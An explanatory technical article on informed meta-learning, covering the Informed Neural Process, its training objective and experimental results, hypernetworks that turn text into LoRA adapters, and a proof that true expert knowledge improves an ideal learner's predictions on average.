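# Expert knowledge as an inductive bias in learned models: whether it generalises, and how spurious correlations and too few training tasks defeat it

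## What it means to give a learning model expert knowledge

A machine-learning model uses example pairs of inputs and outputs to learn a mathematical function that predicts the output for new inputs. People often know something about that function before anyone collects examples. A physician knows that high blood pressure often accompanies heart disease, and a grid operator expects electricity demand to rise in winter. Such statements are expert knowledge, or K for short. They are true, usually incomplete, and in a form that people understand.

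Engineers have long built expert knowledge into models, mostly by reading a statement of that knowledge and designing the model to match. A newer approach trains a model on many problems, each with its own statement, until it can take in a new statement without an engineer's help. This saves labour, but it is unclear whether such a model has learned what the statements mean or only a pattern that happens to hold on its training problems.

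### Why data leave the prediction open

The straight line y = x passes through the points (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). So does the wavy curve y = x + sin(πx), because sin(πx) is zero at every whole number. At x = 0.5, the line predicts 0.5 and the wavy curve predicts 1.5. The three points can't show which is right, and neither could more measurements at whole-number inputs. An expert who knows that the true curve does not oscillate can rule out the wavy one without more data.

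A counting argument shows how general the problem is. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) considers functions whose outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, with sixteen inputs still unobserved. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) fit the data, and exactly 19¹⁵ of them take each possible value at any one unobserved input. A learner that starts with equal probability on every function therefore learns nothing about that input from the data, and each of the 19 values still has probability 1/19. Similarly, the "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory show that all learners are equally accurate when averaged evenly over all possible problems.

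A learner that predicts anything must have an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Tom Mitchell argued this in 1980, and his list of useful biases, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), includes "factual knowledge of the domain". Using expert knowledge as an inductive bias is therefore an old idea. The bias can be a strict restriction, such as allowing a model to draw only straight lines. It can also be what Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls a soft inductive bias, where the model can draw curves too but favours a line when both fit. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the learning algorithms of neural networks also favour certain solutions, perhaps the smoother ones, although no one explicitly designed them to.

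Expert knowledge can still help a learner that has this built-in preference for simplicity. The best argument that it is unnecessary comes from *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023). Real problems are simpler than an even sample of all possible problems would be, and neural networks also favour simplicity, so one general learner can serve many fields without special tailoring. This is a good answer to the theorems, but it does not help much with the three points, because a preference for smoothness picks the line whether or not the line is right. If the line is wrong, more data at well-chosen inputs would correct it, so expert knowledge matters most when those data are missing.

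### Building knowledge in, or training a model to take it in

*Informed Machine Learning*, a survey by von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), lists four places where engineers can build knowledge into a learning system. They can add it to the training data, for instance with examples from a physics simulator. They can restrict the functions the model can represent. For example, a convolutional network, a common design for images, builds in the fact that an object stays the same object when it moves across the picture. They can change the learning algorithm. Or they can leave the training unchanged and discard predictions that break a known constraint.

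The usual way to change the learning algorithm is an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

loss = λ₁ · (misfit to the data) + λ₂ · (complexity of f) + λ₃ · (violation of the knowledge)

The engineer chooses the weights λ. Suppose the model predicts water density in a lake. Deeper water is at least as dense as shallower water, so the third term adds a penalty whenever the predicted density falls with depth. Computing the penalty requires only depths and the model's predictions, so it can be applied even where nobody has measured the density.

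An engineer can also supply expert knowledge as a prior over functions, which assigns a probability to each possible input-output function before the model receives a task's data. In Bayesian statistics, the engineer writes down this prior and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the data. If an expert knows one parameter exactly, the engineer can fix that parameter and estimate the rest.

Only some ways of building knowledge into a model guarantee that the model will obey it. Cui, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge-augmented Deep Learning and Its Applications*, classify changes to a network's architecture as hard integration and the other methods as soft. A suitable architecture makes it impossible for the network to break the rule, whereas a penalty in the loss only discourages it from doing so. Both require skilled labour, and the knowledge has to be formal enough for someone to turn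 it into an equation, a logical rule or a network design. Even requiring that a curve never decrease can take significant engineering effort, and knowledge such as "sales pick up before the holidays, especially for electronics" is harder still to build in.

In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, which first appeared in 2000, Baxter (2011) wrote that hand-supplied bias is limited by how reliable the expert's knowledge is and how much of it can be transferred to the learner. Baxter proposed learning the bias from an environment of related tasks instead. In one experiment described in the paper, Baxter and Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others. Training on many tasks so that a model learns how to learn a new one from little data is now called meta-learning. In Bayesian terms, the model acquires its prior over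 functions from the training tasks.

Ordinary meta-learning doesn't need an engineer to design the prior, but after training the prior is the same for every new task, and an expert's knowledge of the task can't change it. In *Towards Automated Knowledge Integration from Human-Interpretable Representations*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2024; published at ICLR 2025) propose informed meta-learning, in which every training task comes with a piece of expert knowledge, K. The model learns a mapping from K to a prior, written K ↦ p_θ(f|K), where θ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. They tested the idea with a neural network called the Informed Neural Process (INP).

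This approach accepts knowledge in almost any form, including ordinary sentences, but it needs many training tasks, each paired with a statement that fits it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest using related tasks that are better documented. To diagnose a rare disease, for example, a model could train on common diseases, which have plentiful records and textbook descriptions of their symptoms. A more serious drawback is that the model is not guaranteed to obey the knowledge it is given. An INP given a day's minimum and maximum temperature could still predict temperatures outside that range. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar advise using a hand-built model wherever one is available, and in their own test exact Bayesian regression predicted better than the INP.

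### Where the data and the knowledge come from

A task is one learning problem, made up of a hidden function f, some data from f and, where available, a statement K about f. The model sees part of the data, called the context data, and must predict the outputs in the rest, called the target data. For example, the context data might be ten temperature readings from a morning, K might be a forecast in words, and the targets would be the temperatures over the whole day.

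Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that every task arises in the same way:

1. A function f comes from a distribution over functions, p(f).
2. The context and target data come from p(D|f), which adds random noise to the values of f.
3. The knowledge comes from p(K|f), the distribution of true statements that an expert might make about f.

Steps 2 and 3 both depend on f but not on each other. The expert describes the function, not the noise in this particular sample, so once f is fixed, the data carry no further information about the statement. Step 3 is random because people can word the same property in many ways and usually mention only some of the properties. For example, "This function is linear" does not specify the slope or the intercept.

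On this account K might look like just another kind of data. Three assumptions set it apart:

- **People can interpret it.** *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a model its prior through additional datasets that share that prior. This also steers the model, but an expert who thinks that a curve oscillates slowly would have to produce suitable datasets in order to convey it.
- **It is true.** Data contain noise; K does not.
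- **The expert understands in advance how it relates to the task.** Some earlier methods gave a meta-learner the column names of a dataset. The model may discover during training how the names relate to the outputs, but the expert never learns the relationship, and so cannot use the names to steer.

The assumption that the knowledge is true is the hardest of these to meet. Cui and colleagues note that everyday experiential knowledge can be uncertain, imprecise or ambiguous, and experts are sometimes wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar met this assumption in their weather experiment by having the language model GPT-4 write "forecasts" from temperatures already recorded, because real forecasts can be wrong. Their results therefore concern what a model can do with correct knowledge, an easier case than most practitioners face.

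The assumption also implies that p(K|f) should stay the same on new tasks after training, apart from differences in wording. For example, "oscillates slowly" should describe the same curves as before. The mix of functions, p(f), and the noise may change. A change in the mix should do less harm to a model that has learned what the statements mean than to one that has learned something about the mix, for which the same statement can lead to wrong predictions.

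### A running example and a way to score it

Most of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's controlled experiments use one small family of curves:

f(x) = ax + sin(bx) + c

The slope a and the height c are drawn uniformly from [−1, 1], and b, which sets how fast the curve oscillates, is drawn uniformly from [0, 6]. Inputs lie between −2 and 2. At b = 6 almost four full waves fit in that range, and at b = 0 the curve is a straight line. Each observation has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2. A task has up to ten context points and 100 target points, and K contains the values of one or two parameters, or nothing.

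The line and the wavy curve from the start both belong to this family, with a = 1, c = 0 and b equal to 0 or π. Any b between 0 and π also fits the same three points if a = 1 − sin b. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar remark in passing that three distinct points without noise determine a, b and c, but these three points do not. Revealing that a = 1 would leave only the line and the wavy curve as candidates, while revealing b would leave a single curve.

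To measure what knowledge is worth, they compare an informed model with an uninformed baseline: the same kind of model, trained on the same tasks without the expert knowledge. The score is the log-likelihood of the target data. The model predicts a spread of values at each input, in the simplest case a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the log-likelihood is the logarithm of that curve's height at the true value y:

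log p(y) = −½ log(2πσ²) − (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

Higher scores are better. With σ = 0.2, a prediction centred on the truth scores 0.69, while one that misses by 1 scores −11.8. With σ = 1, the same miss scores only −1.4. Narrow predictions in the wrong place score worst, which matters a lot once models start to misinterpret their instructions.

Knowledge helps more when data are few, so a single comparison at one amount of data can flatter it or sell it short. von Rueden, Garcke and Bauckhage (2023), in *How Does Knowledge Injection Help in Informed Machine Learning?*, proposed plotting performance against the amount of data and taking the area between the informed and the uninformed curve. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt this as the ΔAUC score (AUC stands for "area under the curve"):

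ΔAUC = ∫ [informed log-likelihood at n − uninformed log-likelihood at n] dn

where n is the number of context points. They report it as a percentage of the uninformed model's own area. Their averages over 500 test tasks show how it works. Here the uninformed column is the INP with its statement withheld, which performed on a par with a separately trained baseline.

| Context points | Uninformed | Told b | Gain |
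|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −292.7 | −80.9 | 211.8 |
| 1 | −218.1 | −47.8 | 170.3 |
| 3 | −97.4 | −10.8 | 86.6 |
| 5 | −47.0 | 1.6 | 48.6 |
| 10 | −8.5 | 9.1 | 17.6 |

The area between two neighbouring rows is the average of their gains multiplied by the number of context points that separate them. The area from 0 to 1 is about 191, and the four strips total about 749. The uninformed scores enclose an area of about 854, so knowing b gains roughly 88% of that area. The same calculation gives 25% for a and only 11% for c. This order makes sense because one or two noisy points already locate the height of a curve fairly well but hardly constrain how fast it oscillates, and a wrong b puts the waves in the wrong place across the whole range.

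The percentages are harder to interpret with log-likelihood than with the measures used in the original score, such as accuracy, which has a fixed maximum of 100%. Log-likelihood has no fixed maximum, and measuring y in different units shifts every log-likelihood by the same amount. This shift leaves the gains unchanged but changes the uninformed area, and so the percentage. ΔAUC is safest for comparing models on the same tasks, reported alongside the gain at each amount of data.

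## How a model learns what an expert's statement means

The Informed Neural Process (INP) extends the Neural Process, a network that takes in a few data points and returns a distribution over curves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose this network because a statement such as "b = 3" fits many curves, and a model that returned only one could not represent the others. They added a second input for the expert's statement.

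### From statement and data to a prediction

For the curves f(x) = ax + sin(bx) + c, the INP computes a prediction in five steps:

1. A data encoder, a network with three layers, turns each context point (x, y) into a vector of 128 numbers. Adding these vectors gives r_C, which does not depend on the order of the points.
2. A knowledge encoder turns the statement into another vector of 128 numbers, k. The statement itself arrives as numbers. For example, b = 3 becomes (0, 1, 0, 3), where the position of the 1 marks the parameter and the last entry gives its value. When the expert supplies two parameters, the encoder processes each one separately and then combines the results.
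3. The INP adds r_C and k, and another small network turns the sum into a mean μ_z and a spread σ_z.
4. These two define a Gaussian distribution over a latent variable z, a list of numbers that never appears in the data and stands for a whole curve.
5. A decoder with four layers takes one value of z and an input x, and returns the mean and spread of a bell curve for y at that input.

Each draw of z gives one complete candidate curve, and the draws differ where the data and the statement leave the curve open. The prediction averages over all of them:

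p_θ(y | x, D_C, K) = ∫ p(y | x, z) q(z | r_C, k) dz

Here D_C is the context data, q(z | r_C, k) is the probability the INP assigns to each candidate curve given the data and the statement, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of the output y if that candidate is right. The integral has no exact formula, so at test time the INP averages over 32 draws of z. With no context data, q depends on the statement alone and serves as the informed prior p_θ(f|K).

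Since r_C is already a sum over data points, adding k treats the statement much like one more data point. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also tried placing the two vectors end to end, and using the statement to rescale the signals inside the network that processes the data, but addition worked best in most cases.

### Where the meaning comes from

Training should maximise the probability of the target outputs y_T, given the target inputs x_T, the context data and the statement. The integral makes this hard to do directly, because when there are few context points, most sampled values of z fit the targets badly. During training, the encoder therefore also receives the target data, which it turns into a vector r_T, and the INP draws z from q(z | r_T, k), which takes the target data into account.

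This switch needs a correction, which comes from multiplying and dividing by q(z | r_T, k) inside the integral. Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, then gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Its usual name is the ELBO, for "evidence lower bound":

log p_θ(y_T | x_T, r_C, k) ≥ E[log p(y_T | x_T, z)] − KL( q(z | r_T, k) ‖ q(z | r_C, k) )

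E averages over draws of z from q(z | r_T, k). This average is high when the decoder can reconstruct the targets from a z computed from them, so maximising it trains the encoder and decoder to use the same code for curves.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, it is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². In the ELBO, it compares the distribution over z that the encoder forms when it has the targets with the one it forms from the context data and the statement. Subtracting this divergence trains the encoder to predict, from a few points and a statement, the distribution over z that it would form if it had 100 targets.

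Neither the network nor the training objective has any built-in information about waves. The weights start out random, so the knowledge encoder maps (0, 1, 0, 5.5) to an arbitrary vector. Suppose a training task has b = 5.5 and no context points. Its targets trace a fast wave, and the encoder uses them to place z in a region that the decoder is learning to turn into fast waves. Given only the expert's statement, the model places z somewhere else, so the KL term is large. The next training step changes the knowledge encoder so that (0, 1, 0, 5.5) lands closer to the region for fast waves. In the same way, a task with b = 0.4 moves (0, 1, 0, 0.4) towards the region for slow waves. After many such steps, the number that comes with b's marker controls how fast the predicted curves oscillate.

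If the markers for a and b were swapped in every task, the INP would learn the swapped code just as well. To the INP, "b" means whatever relation between statement and data lowered the training loss. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that if this relation changes at test time, the INP is no longer guaranteed to predict well.

The KL term also determines how much uncertainty remains after a statement. Many training tasks have roughly the same b but different slopes and heights, so no single z suits them all. The penalty is smallest when the distribution for "b = 3" has the same mean and variance as the pooled full-data distributions of all the tasks that came with that statement. If one coordinate of z tracked the slope, its values would be spread evenly between −1 and 1 across those tasks, and the best bell curve for the statement alone would have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.58. A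 statement therefore comes to represent an average over the training tasks that came with it, including anything else those tasks happened to share.

Sentences are a partial exception, because a pretrained language model can supply some of their meaning. In the weather experiment, the knowledge encoder is RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. RoBERTa provides information about which forecasts are similar, but the link from a forecast to a temperature curve still has to come from the training tasks.

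### Training with the statement hidden

During training, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar randomly replace k with a vector of zeros, at a rate of 0.3 in the sine experiment. This masking trains the same weights to predict from data alone. An INP that always received a statement during training would make arbitrary predictions for a task without expert knowledge.

Because of masking, the expert doesn't have to give a statement at test time, which is why the INP could match the uninformed baseline without one. With neither data nor a statement, the two vectors sum to zero and the INP uses one fixed distribution over z, its prior for the whole family of curves. Masking also makes it easy to measure the value of a statement, since one can run the same network on the same task with and without it. The designer must choose the masking rate, which was 0.5 in the experiment with photographs and descriptions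 of bird species.

### What the statements were worth

The main experiment used 1,000 training tasks. The table compares the scores for b with those for the other statements. Each score is a total over a task's 100 targets.

| Context points | No statement | a | b | c | a and b | b and c | a and c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −292.7 | −196.2 | −80.9 | −222.1 | −43.1 | −49.3 | −106.8 |
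| 1 | −218.1 | −165.9 | −47.8 | −192.6 | −30.3 | −40.6 | −145.1 |
| 3 | −97.4 | −75.3 | −10.8 | −88.7 | −3.1 | −8.9 | −64.8 |
| 5 | −47.0 | −34.6 | 1.6 | −45.8 | 3.4 | 1.5 | −31.7 |
| 10 | −8.5 | −7.2 | 9.1 | −7.9 | 9.3 | 9.1 | −4.5 |
| 15 | −2.2 | 0.0 | 9.0 | −1.5 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 0.3 |

With no data points, knowing the curve's slope (a) as well as its oscillation (b) raises the score from −80.9 to −43.1. With ten points, adding either the slope or the height (c) to the oscillation gains almost nothing, because ten points are enough to find the slope and height when the oscillation is known.

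Each score has a spread in brackets, such as 225.0 for −292.7. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar label these spreads standard errors of the mean, but they are almost certainly standard deviations across the 500 test tasks. A standard error of 225 would make the gain from b indistinguishable from chance. Dividing 225 by √500 gives about 10, which agrees with the standard errors of roughly 8 to 10 they got by resampling the test tasks for similar scores in another experiment. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gain from b is about 18 times its standard error with no data and about 7 times with ten points. The gain from c with ten points, 0.6, is far too small to distinguish from zero.

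With ten context points, the standard deviation of the scores across tasks is 52.2 without a statement and 12.8 with b. Much of the average gain at that stage therefore probably comes from avoiding a minority of very bad predictions.

For comparison, a forecast made from the exact curves would total about 19, limited only by noise. A forecast that gave the same bell curve at every input, with the mean and variance of this family's outputs, would total about −154. Without data, the INP scores well below −154 when it is given no statement, only a, or only c.

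This is probably because the score treats a task's 100 targets as a set. A good score then requires at least one of the 32 drawn curves to lie close to the true one across the whole range, and few do when three parameters are unknown. Revealing b makes a close match much more likely, so part of the 212-point gain may come from the scoring method. Measured against the constant forecast, the gain from the statement is about 73 points, which is still large.

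### Why the benefit shrinks, and why some of it remains

Bayes' rule explains why knowledge matters most when data are few. In logarithms, it reads:

log p(f | D, K) = log p(f | K) + Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, f) + constant

The statement affects only the prior term, log p(f | K), which does not change as data points are added. Each new point adds a term to the sum, so with enough informative data the sum outweighs the prior and the statement matters less.

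The gain from b, however, is still 17.6 with ten points and 11.2 with fifteen. One explanation is that noisy points at random inputs sometimes leave a fast oscillation undetermined, so an expert's statement still adds information. Another is that the INP does not make full use of its data. The exact Bayesian regression, which has the correct formula for the curves and the correct prior for a, b and c, outperformed it even without any statement, particularly as data accumulated. Some of the remaining gain from b may therefore come from compensating for the network's weakness, in which case a better model of the same data would gain less from it.

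The INP's advantage over exact Bayesian regression is speed. The regression took 8.6 seconds per task on average, because it searches for plausible parameters from scratch each time. A trained INP takes less than 0.004 seconds per task, after about 20 minutes of training. If the training tasks already exist, the INP saves time overall after roughly 140 tasks.

The experiment also showed that a statement and a data point do different work. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar drew sample curves from the INP, a single data point fixed their position near one input, while a value for b changed their shape everywhere. They then measured uncertainty as entropy and split it into two parts:

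total uncertainty = uncertainty about which function is right + noise that would remain if the function were known

Providing b reduced the INP's uncertainty about the function across the whole range of inputs, whereas providing one data point reduced it only near that point. An expert would expect this effect from a statement about oscillation, so it is better evidence than a high average score that the INP interprets b correctly.

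### Known weaknesses of neural processes

Neural processes tend to underfit their context data, so the predicted curve can miss points the model has been given. The model combines all the points into one summed vector, and the decoder never receives them individually. The underfitting became obvious in the weather experiment, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar added attention, which lets the network weight the context points differently for each input at which it predicts.

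In the sine results, when the INP is given a and c, adding one data point lowers its average score from −106.8 to −145.1, a drop of nearly five times its standard error. Exact Bayesian inference with the right prior could not do this on average, because a genuine observation never lowers the expected log-likelihood. The INP probably becomes too confident after that one point and predicts curves with the wrong oscillation.

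Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, analyses a related flaw. An exact Bayesian model has a single joint distribution over all outputs and updates it by conditioning on each new observation. A neural process recomputes its summary vector with the new point included, and nothing forces the result to agree with any such joint distribution. For a simple decoder, Young proves that the resulting gap is at most

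2B_W²B_h² / (σ²(n + 1)²)

where n is the number of context points, σ is the predicted spread, and B_W and B_h limit the size of the decoder's weights and of the encoded points. With all three constants equal to 1, the limit is 0.125 at three points and about 0.0002 at a hundred. The gap is worst below ten points, where expert knowledge is most useful.

Young's measure compares the prediction before and after the new point, so it also counts the change that a correct update would make. As Young acknowledges, a gap of zero would mean the model had ignored the new evidence. The analysis covers only neural processes without a latent variable, and it remains open whether the same rate holds for those with one, such as the INP.

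A third weakness is poor performance when there are few training tasks. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, attribute this to using the same parameters to store the prior and to perform inference from data. Constraining the prior so that it does not overfit a few tasks therefore also damages the inference. In their alternative, z consists of the weights of a second neural network, and separate parameters describe the prior over those weights. A designer can then fix part of the prior, for example at a standard bell curve for the last layer, without limiting how the model learns from data. They did not design this model to take in expert knowledge. An INP's parameters must also interpret statements, so the problem should be worse for an INP.

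### Letting knowledge set the starting weights

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also describe, but did not test, a design for informed meta-learning that uses model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) instead of a neural process. Ordinary MAML learns one set of starting weights from which a network can adapt to any new task in a few steps of gradient descent, which changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The starting weights act as the prior.

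In the informed version, the statement chooses the starting weights. A second network g_θ computes them from K, and the context data then adjust them:

ω_K = g_θ(K)

ω′_K = ω_K − η ∇L(f_ω_K ; D_C)

Here f_ω_K is the network with starting weights ω_K, L is its error on the context data, ∇L is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η is the step size. Training adjusts g_θ so that, after the step, the network predicts the targets well.

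Starting weights work as a prior only while the number of training steps is small, or where the data leave some weights undetermined. For example, a model f(x) = wx might have a true slope of 1 but be trained on one noisy observation of 1.2 at x = 1, with each step covering a quarter of the distance to the best fit. One step from w = 0 gives w = 0.3. If the expert's statement sets the start at w = 1, one step gives w = 1.05. With many more steps, w would converge to 1.2 from either start, and the statement would have no effect.

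Unlike the INP, this design maps each statement to one set of weights, and so to a single function, even when many functions fit the statement. Two tasks with the same statement start from the same weights, and the model can't represent its uncertainty before it receives any data.

### Turning text into adapter weights

Researchers have used a similar idea to adapt language models since at least 2021, and by 2023 some of them were generating the changes from written text. A language model has billions of weights, too many to generate from a description, so recent systems mostly generate a small correction called a LoRA adapter (from "low-rank adaptation"). For a weight matrix W₀, the adapted matrix is

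W = W₀ + BA

where B has few columns and A has few rows. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter with eight columns in B and eight rows in A contains only 65,536. A network that produces the weights of another network is a hypernetwork, and it has the same role here as g_θ.

*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trained a hypernetwork that turns a written task description into an adapter for the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct in a single pass. On ten reasoning benchmarks outside the training tasks, the adapted model averaged 67.7%, according to the summary *LoRA Adapters On Tap*. A single adapter trained on all 479 training tasks, which did not depend on any description, reached 66.3%.

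This single adapter is the closest thing to an uninformed baseline, and the descriptions improved on it by only 1.4 percentage points. The margin may be small because a benchmark question already contains most of the information that a description of the benchmark would add. Adapters trained separately for each benchmark did better than Text-to-LoRA, averaging 75.8% against 74.0% on eight of the benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training*.

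The descriptions do have an effect, however. On a conference poster, Charakorn and colleagues report that scores fell when they gave the hypernetwork a description that did not match the task.

They also compared two ways of training the hypernetwork. One trains it to copy the weights of existing adapters, and the other trains it to produce adapters that make the model answer correctly. Training on answers did better on unseen tasks, averaging 66.3% against 61.8% in the comparison The Decoder reports.

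*LoRAGen* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why a hypernetwork trained to copy weights can learn the wrong thing. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves their product BA unchanged, so very different pairs of matrices can have exactly the same effect on the language model. Among 112 adapters, the researchers found that tasks with similar descriptions tended to have similar products BA, but they found no such relation for A and B separately. A hypernetwork that has to reproduce A and B must therefore learn arbitrary details that no description could predict.

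Huang and colleagues trained their own generator to match the product instead. It starts from random noise and can produce different adapters for the same description, so it represents a distribution over weights given a text. This restores the uncertainty that a single set of starting weights cannot express. The generator scored 40.2% on seven unseen tasks, nearly 5% above competing generators. On tasks from its training collection, it reached 96.0% of the performance of individually trained adapters with one language model but only 72.7% with another.

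The design also affects how much of a text reaches the adapter. Text-to-LoRA compresses a description into one vector, as the INP does with a statement. This may be enough for "b = 3", but a long passage contains more information than a single vector can easily hold. *SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead collects many vectors from every layer of the language model as it processes the passage, and generates the adapter from all of them. The adapted model can then answer questions about the passage without the passage in its prompt.

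A language model can also read a description directly in its prompt, without an adapter. *Parametric Skills* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods using written task instructions. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 93.4% of the time when a hypernetwork had turned the instructions into an adapter, and 75.9% of the time when the instructions were in the prompt. For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, the figures were 90.2% and 24.5%. On SkillEval, a test of more complex computer work, the same small model gained only 0.04 points from the adapter.

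These comparisons do not isolate the effect of moving text from the prompt into the weights, because Zhao and colleagues had also trained the hypernetwork on many examples of instructions in use. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *vSFT*. They took tasks that both methods had failed at first and supplied the same feedback on the failed attempts, either in the prompt or through an adapter. The adapter steered the next attempt more reliably.

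Wen and colleagues train their hypernetwork on feedback, a situation, and the action that the language model took there during a successful attempt. The language model receives only the situation, while the hypernetwork receives the feedback and must produce an adapter that makes the successful action more probable. This setup matches the INP's, with feedback replacing the expert's statement and actions replacing target data. The hypernetwork learns what "check the drawer first" means from the actions that followed such feedback in training.

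## Why expert knowledge should improve predictions on average

Designers give a model an expert's statement because they expect it to improve the model's predictions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that such statements improve an ideal learner's predictions on average over many tasks. A trained network only approximates the ideal learner, and its errors in using a statement can harm its predictions more than the information in the statement helps them.

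### The theorem and a small example

The theorem measures predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in the INP's training objective. If the outputs y follow the distribution p and a learner predicts q, the divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous outputs. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. For a fair coin, a learner that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has a divergence of 0.51 (all logarithms here are natural). That is also the extra log loss the learner pays, on average, for predicting q instead of p. Log loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, −log q(y), so lower is better.

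Theorem 1 of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar states that, at any input x,

E[ KL( p(y|x,f) ‖ p(y|x,D_C,K) ) ] ≤ E[ KL( p(y|x,f) ‖ p(y|x,D_C) ) ]

Here p(y|x,f) is the true distribution of the output, which someone who knew the function f would predict. The learner predicts from the context data D_C and the statement K on the left, and from the data alone on the right. E is the average over functions, datasets and statements. The prediction made with the statement is, on average, at least as close to the true distribution as the one made without it.

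Suppose only three functions are possible: A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. At the input of interest, y is 1 under A and C and 0 under B. There is no noise and no context data, so without an expert's statement the learner gives y = 1 a probability of 0.7. The expert then says whether the function is A. If the function is A, the probability of y = 1 rises to 1. If not, B and C remain, with B three times as likely as C, and the probability falls to 0.25.

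| True function | Probability | Log loss without the statement | Log loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.36 | 1.39 |
| Average | | 0.61 | 0.22 |

When the true function is C, the learner's probability for the right answer drops from 0.7 to 0.25, even though the expert tells the truth and the learner reasons correctly. The learner could avoid this only by doing worse when the function is B, which happens three times as often as C. So one bad prediction after a true statement is no evidence that a model has misinterpreted the statement.

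The statistician I. J. Good published a similar result about decisions in 1967. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates it with two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet pays $1 if the chosen horse wins and costs $2 if it loses, so betting loses 50 cents on average and it is better not to bet. But one horse wins three-quarters of the time in rain, and the other wins three-quarters of the time in sunshine. A gambler who hears an accurate weather forecast can therefore bet on the likelier winner and gain 25 cents on average, although one such bet in four still loses.

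### The proof

The proof begins by splitting the divergence into two parts:

KL(p ‖ q) = −H(p) − Σ p(y) · log q(y)

H(p) = −Σ p(y) · log p(y) is the entropy of p, the average log loss of someone who predicts p and is right to do so. With p = p(y|x,f), this part depends only on the function and the noise. It is the same with and without the statement, so it cancels. (The published proof gives it the wrong sign, which for the same reason does no harm.)

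The remaining quantity is the expected log loss of the prediction q. Many functions could have produced the same data and statement. Averaging their true output distributions, weighted by each function's posterior probability, gives the ideal learner's prediction, p(y|x,D_C,K). In the example, y really is 1 in a quarter of the cases where the expert says "not A". The ideal learner's expected log loss is therefore the entropy of its prediction, and the same is true for the learner without the statement.

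The theorem thus reduces to a standard fact of information theory, that conditioning never raises average entropy:

E[ H(y|x,D_C,K) ] ≤ E[ H(y|x,D_C) ]

This is true because the prediction without the statement is a mixture of the predictions given each possible statement. The entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts. In the example, 0.7 is the mixture 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25. Its entropy is 0.61, while the average entropy of its parts is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.22.

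An individual statement can still raise entropy. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapted their theorem from *In-Context In-Context Learning with Transformer Neural Processes* (Ashman, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024), in which the learner receives additional datasets from the same source instead of a statement. Ashman and colleagues assert in their proof sketch that entropy does not rise for any additional datasets, which is too strong. If A, B and C had probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, hearing "not A" would move the probability of y = 1 from 0.9 to 0.5 and raise the entropy from 0.33 to 0.69. The average over both possible answers would still fall to 0.14, and their theorem requires only that the average not rise.

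### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that knowledge and data are independent once the function is fixed, so that p(y|x,f) is still the true distribution of y after the learner has seen the data and the expert's statement. This assumption fails if the expert knows something about the noise in the targets. Suppose that, given the function, y is decided by a fair coin flip, and the expert reveals the result. The learner's log loss falls to zero, but its divergence from the 50–50 distribution p(y|x,f) becomes infinite. The theorem as stated then fails, but knowledge still lowers log loss because the entropy inequality doesn't require independence.

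This distinction matters for the weather experiment, where GPT-4 based each forecast on 48 temperatures from the same day as the targets. The forecasts could therefore reveal measurement errors as well as the underlying temperature curve. An expert who had seen only the context data would not cause this problem, provided the learner accounted for the expert having seen that data.

**Predictions come from the exact posterior.** The ideal learner applies Bayes' rule with the correct distribution of functions, the correct noise and the correct p(K|f), the probability that experts say K when the true function is f. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) examines what can happen when the learner does not know how extra information relates to the outcome. For example, a doctor deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis learns the patient's neighbourhood, but knows only how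 common each disease is overall, not how this varies between neighbourhoods.

Suppose half of such patients have tuberculosis, and the doctor starts with a uniform prior over the possible relations between disease and neighbourhood. After one tuberculosis case from a neighbourhood, Bayes' rule gives the next patient from there a 0.57 probability of having the disease. If the neighbourhoods do not differ, the doctor would have predicted better by ignoring the address. Grünwald and Halpern show that, for a wide class of standard priors and small samples, ignoring the information gives a better worst-case result. With more records, using it does almost no harm in the worst case and helps substantially in most other cases.

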